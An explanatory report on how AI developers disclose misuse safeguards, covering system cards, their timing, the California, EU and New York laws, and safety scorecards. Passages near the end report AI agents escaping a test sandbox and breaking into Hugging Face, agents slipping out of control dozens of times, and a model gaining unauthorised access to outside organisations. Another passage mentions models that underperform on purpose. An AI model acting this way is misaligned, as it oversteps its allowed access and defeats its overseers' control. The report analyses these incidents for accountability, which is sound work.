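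xAI said that it had deployed "filters" against biological and chemical weapons without explaining what they were. It also reported that even without them Grok 4 answered none of the harmful requests in its test by default, and 1% with a jailbreak. Those figures are far inside the limit of one in 20 in xAI's framework. Yet Stein-Perlman found that the model did not refuse direct requests about making sarin, a nerve agent. He allowed that xAI might have chosen narrow safeguards that worked well within their limits. Readers couldn't tell, because xAI had not published what the filters were supposed to cover or the results of any outside assessment.

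Meta was not among the four companies that had said their models might be dangerous in biology, so it had made no claim about safeguards for him to assess. He wrote that companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind "are doing basically nothing on safety". In 2025, an outsider had enough information to debate whether Anthropic's evidence was good enough, but had hardly any evidence to examine from Google, xAI or Meta. Those three companies may have disclosed more since then.

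### Secrecy and outside checks

OpenAI calls the safeguards section of its Astra card a public summary of a fuller internal report, which it used in deciding that the safeguards were sufficient for release. It withheld some details because they could help attackers.

OpenAI found that jailbreaks were considerably easier to discover when its internal attackers could see the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies. Publishing the same material would give criminals the same advantage. That advantage would also be hard to remove, since a developer can patch a single jailbreak faster than it can redesign a whole set of safeguards.

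The argument that publishing details would help attackers applies to techniques, classifier rules and examples of what gets through. It is much weaker for the hours of testing, the number of attempts, the tester's level of access, the false-positive rate and the number of serious breaks. Anthropic published most of these details from Trajectory Labs' testing, including the 11 disputed cases, without giving readers a usable method of attack. A general warning about attackers therefore doesn't explain why a company would publish no results.

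Outsiders can judge from these documents how well a company reports its work, but not whether its safeguards work. In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for example, the Centre for AI Security and Safety compared the card's transparency and verifiability with those of earlier cards and of OpenAI's and Google's cards. It did not test the models.

Private review lets an independent tester see the confidential details, attack the system and publish a conclusion without revealing how to repeat the attack. Parts of this already exist. OpenAI showed its detailed biological attack scenarios to selected outsiders for feedback, and told the four private organisations that tested its safeguards which layer had blocked them. But OpenAI chose the testers, set the criteria and wrote the public account, and readers do not know who the four organisations are. Anthropic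 names its testers but makes the final decision on which of their findings count, as it did with Trajectory Labs.

A reviewer is more convincing if it can publish in its own words, including any disagreement with the developer. SecureBio did this for GPT-6.2 Astra, reporting that an early version relied heavily on its classifiers. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 also quotes METR at length on a different question, how far the model could automate AI research. METR said that a source it could not disclose had made it more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Readers still had to trust METR, but they knew that hidden evidence existed and how it had affected METR's conclusion. A reviewer of misuse safeguards could do the same. It could also repeat the tests after release, since Stein-Perlman also found it unclear whether companies always kept their safeguards on.

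## Which developers publish, and which publish late, in part or not at all

Google, xAI and Meta have published more about misuse since 2025. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is over 90 pages and includes tests of how much misuse the safeguards catch and how well they withstand attacks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use and the model's ability to help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Meta has written a Safety & Preparedness Report for its model Muse Spark, one of eight documents that the essay *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines. Several other developers of powerful models still have no public framework.

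What outsiders lose depends on what is missing:

- Without a framework, they don't know which abilities would lead the company to add safeguards or hold a model back.
- Without a system card, they don't know what the company tested. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1.
- With a late card, they find out only after the public has used the model for weeks, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.
- With a card that refers back to an older one, they have to assume that the old results still apply. Google's cards for the Gemini 3.5 models work this way.
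- A card or technical paper may also leave out dangerous capabilities. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) listed no biology or chemistry tests at all for DeepSeek's R1.

The table covers ten developers, and entries based on older evidence carry older dates. Most of the entries on missing frameworks come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reviews nine companies using evidence up to 3 June. A dash marks a point that the outside reviews do not settle.

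| Developer | Public framework | Model | Card or equivalent | Dangerous-capability tests | Safeguard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Release day, 9 November 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes, April 2025; under revision | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, April 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | Yes | Yes |
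| xAI | Yes, 2025 | Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | Yes | Yes, on malicious use |
| Meta | Yes, expanded by June 2026 | Muse Spark | Safety & Preparedness Report | — | — |
| Z.ai | None by June 2026 | — | — | — | — |
| Alibaba | None by June 2026 | — | — | — | — |
| DeepSeek | None by June 2026 | R1 (January 2025) | Safety section in a paper, September 2025 | None for biology or chemistry | Yes, in the later paper |
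| Mistral | No full framework by June 2026 | — | — | — | — |
| Moonshot | None by December 2025 | Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Technical paper, same month | None | Yes, red-teaming |

The entries on safeguard tests for Anthropic and OpenAI are based on the companies' detailed September system cards. Anthropic says on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, that the new card also covers safety results "in depth".

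A "yes" in the framework column can mean very different things. xAI has renamed its policy the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and tested Grok 4.20 under it. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. METR had counted xAI among the companies with conditions for halting a release, so careful readers can disagree about whether a company has committed to such conditions.

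### What counts as release day

Google's newest leading model is Gemini 4 Carbon, not Gemini 4 Argon. Google gave Carbon to selected cybersecurity defenders on 28 October. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, reported that the company wanted to gather feedback and improve the guardrails before a broad release. Google made the model generally available on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

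A card published on 10 November would have been on time for the public but almost two weeks late for the defenders. The general release matters more for misuse, because people Google hasn't vetted then get access, whereas Google can brief a small group of vetted users privately. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's dated list, did not include Carbon when its newest entry was from 5 November, but Google may have published a card elsewhere or added one later.

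The list also doesn't reliably show whether a card was late, because it gives only one date per card, for when it was "published or updated". It dates the Gemini 2.5 Pro card 27 June 2025, more than two months after the first version appeared. An outsider who wants to know what Google disclosed at launch needs a saved copy. Anthropic makes this easier by putting a changelog at the front of its Claude Fable 5 card. Two days after release, the company recorded corrections there, including to mislabelled charts and its description of one set of safeguards.

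### Who kept the Seoul promise

Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments had until February 2025 to publish a framework. Ten of the original sixteen had done so by December 2025, according to METR's list in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had not. Of the four companies that joined later, Magic and NVIDIA had each published a framework.

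Mistral and Z.ai had promised to publish safety frameworks, but neither had published a full one by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had not signed the commitment and had published nothing, so outsiders know as little about their policies as about those of Mistral and Z.ai.

Some published frameworks also omit elements that the commitments seem to require. METR found that all twelve published policies describe safeguards for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds and only nine give conditions for halting a release. Cohere and NVIDIA do neither. Cohere concentrates on harms that matter to its business customers, such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and does not state what it would do with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

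### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cards of 2025

In late March 2025, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet. On 2 April, Google DeepMind said it had tested the model before release and that a safety report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that there was still no model card a week later. Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after launch.

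Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called its information on safety tests "meager", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*. Google promised in the card to publish a full technical report after the 2.5 series became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. It published the technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), in June.

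Critics thought the delay broke three promises. Google had agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to include the results of adversarial testing and, where it was responsible to disclose them, dangerous-capability evaluations. Google had made similar pledges under a G7 code that October and again in Seoul. Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had broken its promises.

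The disagreement is over what counts as a release. The White House pledge, as Nolan and Kahn describe it, ties the report to a model's public release. Google tied its detailed report to general availability, a later stage that it scheduled itself. The public could already use the model in March, so under Google's reading, a company could postpone its report for as long as it labeled a popular product a "preview".

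British lawmakers took up the case in August and accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. In Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), the company replied that it was keeping its commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had tested Gemini 2.5. In April, it had not answered reporters who asked whether it had submitted the model to British or American government testers. Its August reply left unclear whether the institute had tested the model before its public release.

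None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro had weak safeguards. If Google tested the model before release, as it said, it had results in March that outsiders could not see. For three weeks they had only Google's statement that it had done the testing, and Google did not publish most of the detail until June.

Other companies' reports were also late or brief that year. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the system card, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short and too vague. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, but its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks later.

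The version of xAI's framework that limits answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions has the same date as the card. Grok 4 was well within the limit, but because xAI published both documents after launch, readers also couldn't tell whether it had chosen the limit before it knew the result.

### Cards that refer back

Google next began publishing model cards that leave much of the detail to earlier ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), from May, refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for training data, safety policies, test methods and acceptable uses, and to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card for risks and safeguards. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) refers them to the Gemini 3 Pro card for safety policies. The fullest account of dangerous capabilities in that series is in Google's separate *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*. Readers may have to open five documents to learn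 how Google protects Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Referring back to an earlier model's card can be sensible. Google's framework doesn't require a full assessment of every new version, and repeating old text in each card wouldn't help readers. Google argued that Gemini 3.5 Flash, a newer and smaller model, was unlikely to reach any of the framework's critical levels because the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached none of them.

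The scores in the card support this argument better for some dangers than for others. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of academic knowledge (40.2% against 44.4%), but higher on a test of command-line coding (76.2% against 70.3%), and coding skill matters for hacking. Google did run extra cyber tests, because earlier models in the series had reached its alert threshold, and reported that the new model remained below the critical level. The card gives no figures for those tests, so readers don't know how far below.

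The model cards for Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (July 2026) do not report whether either model reaches Google's lower CBRN threshold. Google added that threshold in April, but both cards rely on the CBRN assessment in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, published in February, and mention only the critical levels.

The refusal results are also hard to use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) gives only changes from the previous model. The score for unsafe text answers, where lower is better, fell by 8.14 percentage points, and unjustified refusals rose by 5.32 points. The first figure could mean a drop from 10% to about 2%, or from 40% to about 32%. Readers can't get the starting point from an older card, because Google warns that it has changed its tests and that the results are not directly comparable. They can tell that the new model refuses more, but not whether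 the reduction in unsafe answers was worth the increase in unjustified refusals.

The October report on Gemini 4 Argon is much better. It covers CBRN weapons, cyberattack and manipulation separately, with sections on outside testing for each, and discusses whether the model might recognise tests or underperform on purpose. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced Google's approach to the public in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published the same day as the model's card. In 18 months Google went from a six-page report published late to one of the longest misuse assessments of any developer, so judgements of its openness from 2025 are out of date.

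### Why page counts mislead

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 has 319 pages and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 has 77. These lengths don't measure how much each company disclosed about misuse, because Anthropic's card also covers the model's alignment and many tests of its abilities, such as running a simulated vending-machine business.

Counting only the relevant pages is better than counting them all. Google's Argon report has about 34 pages on whether people could misuse the model's abilities and eight on tests of the safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 has 16 pages on biology and chemistry. The Future of Life Institute counted more than ten evaluations in those pages, some with human baselines.

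Even relevant pages vary in value. SecureBio's two figures for how GPT-6 Astra handled harmful and benign biology requests fit in a sentence and reveal more about the finished product than several pages of refusal rates for the bare model. A long card can also omit something important. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card, for example, leaves the case on biological risk to a separate Risk Report. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* explains that Google puts full results in safety reports and summaries in its model cards, so counting the cards' pages would understate what Google publishes.

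The length of a system card matters less than whether it states what the company tested, which safeguards were running, how long attackers tried, what got through and how many legitimate requests the safeguards blocked. A ten-page card could include all of this.

### What developers without frameworks disclose

DeepSeek published safety results for R1 without having a framework or calling anything a system card. The results appeared in September 2025, eight months after the model's release, in a long safety section in the supplement to DeepSeek's Nature paper. DeepSeek tested the model on public and in-house safety benchmarks, in many languages and against jailbreaks. It judged R1's own safety to be moderate, about level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and better with DeepSeek's risk-control system switched on. It also acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could give more workable plans for making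 explosives, and that further training could remove the model's protections.

This disclosure is frank, and in some ways more useful than xAI's one-line mention of "filters" from the same summer. But the risk-control system runs on DeepSeek's own service, and R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone who downloads it gets the version with moderate safety unless they add their own system.

Moonshot's July 2025 technical paper on Kimi K2 has a shorter safety section. The company used an open-source red-teaming tool to attack Kimi K2 and some competing Chinese models on subjects including chemical and biological weapons and cybercrime. It then compared how often each model gave a safe answer.

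Both papers measure which requests a model complies with, but not what it could do for someone who had removed its refusals. For open-weight models, the second measurement is more important, because users can undo the refusal training.

Z.ai and Alibaba disclose other things. Z.ai was the only one of the four companies without a framework in the 2026 index to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, and reviewers credited it with some measures for handling incidents and for risks from using its models internally. They found Alibaba more open than its Chinese peers about misalignment. That is valuable, but it doesn't help readers judge whether people could misuse the model. The institute listed no comparable progress for Mistral or DeepSeek. (These companies' grades and the way their models behave in common tests are separate evidence.)

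### The reasons for not publishing

OpenAI said it didn't publish a system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 because the model was "not a frontier model". This is a fair reason to skip some dangerous-capability evaluations, since a model weaker than one the company has already tested probably can't help an attacker more. The White House pledge covered only models that went beyond the state of the art, so OpenAI may have kept to its wording.

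Being no more capable than an earlier model is a poor reason to skip a new model's safeguard tests, because a less capable model can easily refuse less. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as no more capable overall than the earlier Fable 5 and relied partly on Fable 5's assessment, but it still published a card for Opus 5. When Anthropic later tested both models on claude.ai, Opus 5 gave harmful help about three times as often as Fable 5. Readers could not have inferred this from a card about Fable 5.

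Google's reason for waiting with Gemini 2.5 Pro was that the model was a preview. That label reflects the company's plans, and an attacker can misuse a preview as easily as a finished product, though a company may well want to finish a model before writing about it at length. Labels can also change later, as in May 2025, when an update to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* card renamed the March version "Experimental". An experimental model may never get a full card. Google's list has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, only a footnote that it was "released as an experimental model only".

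The Seoul commitments let developers withhold risky or commercially sensitive information. That can't justify publishing no document at all, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published tests of their safeguards without giving attackers instructions. It also doesn't explain a late system card well, because the company eventually publishes the information. The exception could cover a short delay while a developer fixes a particular weakness, but Google did not give that reason for publishing late in 2025.

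Cost is a better excuse for a small company than for Google or Alibaba. Studies of novices in real laboratories and weeks of expert red-teaming are expensive, but a basic card is not. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long, and a developer that already compares its model with competitors on coding and mathematics can add a table of refusals and over-refusals fairly cheaply. Moonshot reported refusals, though not over-refusals, using an open-source tool. A framework takes staff time and limits the developer's freedom somewhat, and the limits may be the more important deterrent.

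Critics of the 2025 delays suspected competition, a reason that no company would offer. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first had grown and that standards were slipping across the industry. That fits the fact that Google, OpenAI and xAI all released models before their cards were ready. But it doesn't explain why companies under even greater pressure in late 2026 published longer reports, some on the day of release. Competition may tempt companies to publish late, but public criticism and new legal duties can evidently push them to publish sooner and in more detail.

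The Future of Life Institute links limited publication by Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek to their deference to national regulators. Its reviewers called complete reliance on government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI, though they accepted that China's regulatory environment accounted for much of these companies' ratings. A strict regulator could protect the public better than a voluntary policy that a company can rewrite. But researchers and foreign governments can't compare safeguards described only in private filings, and approving a chatbot in one country does little to control copies of its weights in another. For open-weight models downloaded around the world, a national regulator can replace public disclosure only if it tests what the model can do without its safeguards and publishes the results.

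## What the law makes developers disclose

Until the end of 2025, American developers had no legal duty to publish a safety framework, though some had promised to. On 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made publication a legal duty for some developers. The European Union already had rules for the most powerful models, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. The laws cover different developers, and some of the documents they require go only to officials.

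### What California requires

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model", meaning one that takes more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Most of its duties fall only on large frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Under the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it:

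- sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and tests for them;
- applies safeguards and reviews whether they are adequate before release;
- uses outsiders to assess both the risks and the safeguards;
- protects unreleased model weights from theft.

The law doesn't set any threshold or level of protection, so a company can satisfy it with a framework that commits the company to little. But the company must then follow that framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with its reasons.

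A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A smaller developer's report only has to cover basics such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outsiders were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card that includes the required information counts as the report.

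This would settle a dispute like the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the duty applies once a developer makes a frontier model available to a third party for use, even if the developer calls the release a "preview". The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Google might have relied on that exemption for giving cybersecurity defenders early access to Gemini 4 Carbon, since it wanted their feedback, though they presumably also used the model in their own work.

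Even a report published on time may contain little about safeguards. SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose a harmless response rate, an over-refusal rate or the number of hours testers spent looking for jailbreaks. A company could probably comply with a few paragraphs on its risk assessments, unless it has promised such tests in its own framework.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out much misuse. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon qualifies, but a cyberattack qualifies only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal closely directs a model in attacking a hospital network, the attack therefore seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does.

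The law is stricter about dangerous information than some of the companies' own policies. It excludes information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source isn't a foundation model, the broad class of AI model that includes chatbots. A developer therefore can't use this exclusion for a dangerous answer just because a competitor's chatbot gives the same one.

### Redactions and fines

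SB 53 lets a developer black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Under the Seoul commitments, by contrast, a company could leave something out without telling readers. But SB 53 does not require the developer to send the full text to the state, so officials may not see it unless they open an investigation.

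A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fine. The same section of the law sets no fine for smaller frontier developers, although they have to publish reports too.

For a company with $10 billion in yearly sales, a $1 million fine in California would be 0.01% of those sales. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, or $300 million in this example. California's fines can add up over several violations, but bad publicity and the risk of a lawsuit probably deter a company this size more than the fines do.

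### Which models are above the line

The threshold of 10^26 operations was meant to pick out the most advanced models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the company's data on how its models have improved in the first stage of training. It also discloses that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, as Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of those models had advanced the frontier of what AI can do.

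A different way of counting doesn't explain this. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, an Anthropic employee clarified that the company's figure also includes that later training.

SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report for a model below the compute threshold, even from a company as large as Anthropic. California law therefore didn't require Anthropic to publish system cards for most of its 2026 models. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained, or started training, at least one model above the threshold. A commenter on the same post thought Anthropic's statement was consistent with its largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more compute than that.

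Later training can also bring a model above the reporting threshold. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the first stage of training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^25, so the model needs no report. If the developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 to improve the model, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version needs a report. Outsiders can't check the total because the report doesn't have to state how much computing the developer used.

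Some well-known open-weight models are far below the line. A common estimate of training computation multiplies six by the number of parameters active at a time and by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. DeepSeek built R1 on a model with 37 billion active parameters, which it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about a thirtieth of California's threshold, and the further training that produced R1 added little computation. So DeepSeek could have sold R1 in California without publishing anything about biological weapons, whatever its revenue. Newer Chinese models may have used much more computation.

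California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition. The department must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. It can only make recommendations, so changing the definition would take a new law.

### What the EU's regulator sees

The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold ten times lower than California's. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it sets no minimum revenue. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be covered in Europe but not in California. R1 would be below both thresholds, though the European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds.

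Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, and most of the large ones have chosen to show this by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code the Commission published in July 2025. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code, while xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer had signed. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply.

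Signers of the safety chapter give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted framework and a detailed report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The Office's staff may therefore know a good deal about how a company's safeguards perform. The risks that signers must assess include CBRN weapons and offensive hacking, including hacking directed by a person, which SB 53 mostly leaves out.

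The public is entitled to much less. Signers publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken the safeguards. They need not publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. When California passed SB 53, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that the law requires public reports, while similar duties under the AI Act involve disclosure directly to regulators.

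A European developer can therefore have a framework that outsiders cannot read. Mistral, which signed the code but had published no full framework by June 2026, may be an example. If it sells a model above the EU's threshold, it should have given the AI Office a framework, although the Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. Mistral's signature doesn't prove that it has filed one, so outsiders can't tell whether the company has no framework or has shown one only to officials.

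### New York and China

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the first version. The new text closely resembles California's law, including the wording of some of the legislature's findings.

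New York's law uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains. Both laws make frameworks and transparency reports public and keep incident reports confidential. New York allows 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois has its own law, SB 315, which starts in 2027.

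New York's main addition is a register. Large developers must sign up with a new state office by 1 January 2027, name their owners and contacts, and share the cost of running the scheme. The register will give officials a list of the companies that consider themselves covered, which outsiders can't work out from published documents. The state's attorney general also set up a unit in November to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

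China regulates public services more than models. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must assess the chatbot's safety and file with the internet regulator. The regulator publishes lists of approved services, but not their safety assessments.

A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 requires a service to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's code has a comparable figure. But the company assembles the questions, and the standard's risk categories are mostly about political content, discrimination, and commercial and personal rights. Passing is therefore little evidence of whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

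### Alleged violations

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity. The watchdog argued that this rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

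OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for that ability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

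The case concerns a model's own misbehaviour, but the same argument could arise over a misuse safeguard. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it doesn't excuse breaking a framework on the same grounds. A company's best defence is therefore to argue that its framework never required the step in question, which rewards vague drafting. Meta's rule that a model with "High" risk stays inside the company would be much easier to enforce than Google's promise of approval by "the appropriate governance function". Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

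In a more serious event in July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this to the state. The law's "critical safety incidents" mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

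California sued OpenAI under older laws instead. The attorney general served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and filed the suit on 16 November. The title page of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its internal policies, and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

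If that figure is right, the public learned it from a lawsuit nearly eleven months after California's disclosure law took effect. The state apparently lacks full information too. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on any of this yet.

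The EU has moved more slowly but is also asking about misuse. Its AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026. In October it sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

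Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month.

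### Who can now read what

| Document | California | New York, from 2027 | EU code | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Public | AI Office; public summary if necessary | Not part of the filing |
| Assessment of a released model | Public summary | Public report | AI Office; public summary if necessary | Regulator only |
| Serious incidents | State only | State only | AI Office only | Not part of the filing |

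Frameworks and system cards were already public before California's law, and large developers can no longer drop them for models above the law's threshold. The confidential reports it requires on incidents and on the risks of using models internally are mostly new, so officials have gained information without the public losing any. The EU's code is more likely to replace public disclosure, because a developer can satisfy the regulator with a long report and publish only a short summary.

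The gap among the big American companies has narrowed as Google, xAI and Meta have published more. The new duties probably helped, and Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has the same "Safety & Security" label as the chapter of the EU's code. But Google had faced public criticism, and Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed cards before any law required them, so the timing alone doesn't show how much the law achieved.

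The gap in disclosure between those companies and developers without a public framework, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, has probably grown. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, so whether it must publish one depends on how much computation its models used, which outsiders don't know. Smaller developers can also fall below that revenue threshold. The law therefore adds the most public information about companies that had already published something, and the least about developers of open-weight models.

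In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange the confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would help a state compare one company's incidents with another's. California will publish yearly summaries starting in 2027. New York will start in 2028, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Both states must combine the incidents and remove identifying details, so readers may learn how many there were but not which developers had them.

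## Expert scorecards of developers

Two non-profits have published safety grades for AI developers. SaferAI, which researches AI risk management, scored the promises in twelve companies' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute asked a panel of experts to give nine companies letter grades based on a much wider range of evidence, including how their products had behaved.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

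SaferAI compared AI companies' promises with the way older high-risk industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, manage danger. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, turned that standard into 65 criteria and scored each company on all of them, making 780 separate judgements. The criteria fall into four groups, which count equally:

- identifying risks, including dangers the company has not yet listed;
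- analysing risks, which covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements trigger a response;
- treating risks, through misuse safeguards, protection of weights and monitoring;
- governance, meaning who decides, who checks the decision and what the public learns.

A framework gets 10% on a criterion for barely mentioning the subject, 25% for partly covering it and 50% for covering it moderately well. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

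| Company | Overall | Treating | Governance | Identifying | Analysing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 49% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% | 38% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 15% | 23% | 27% |
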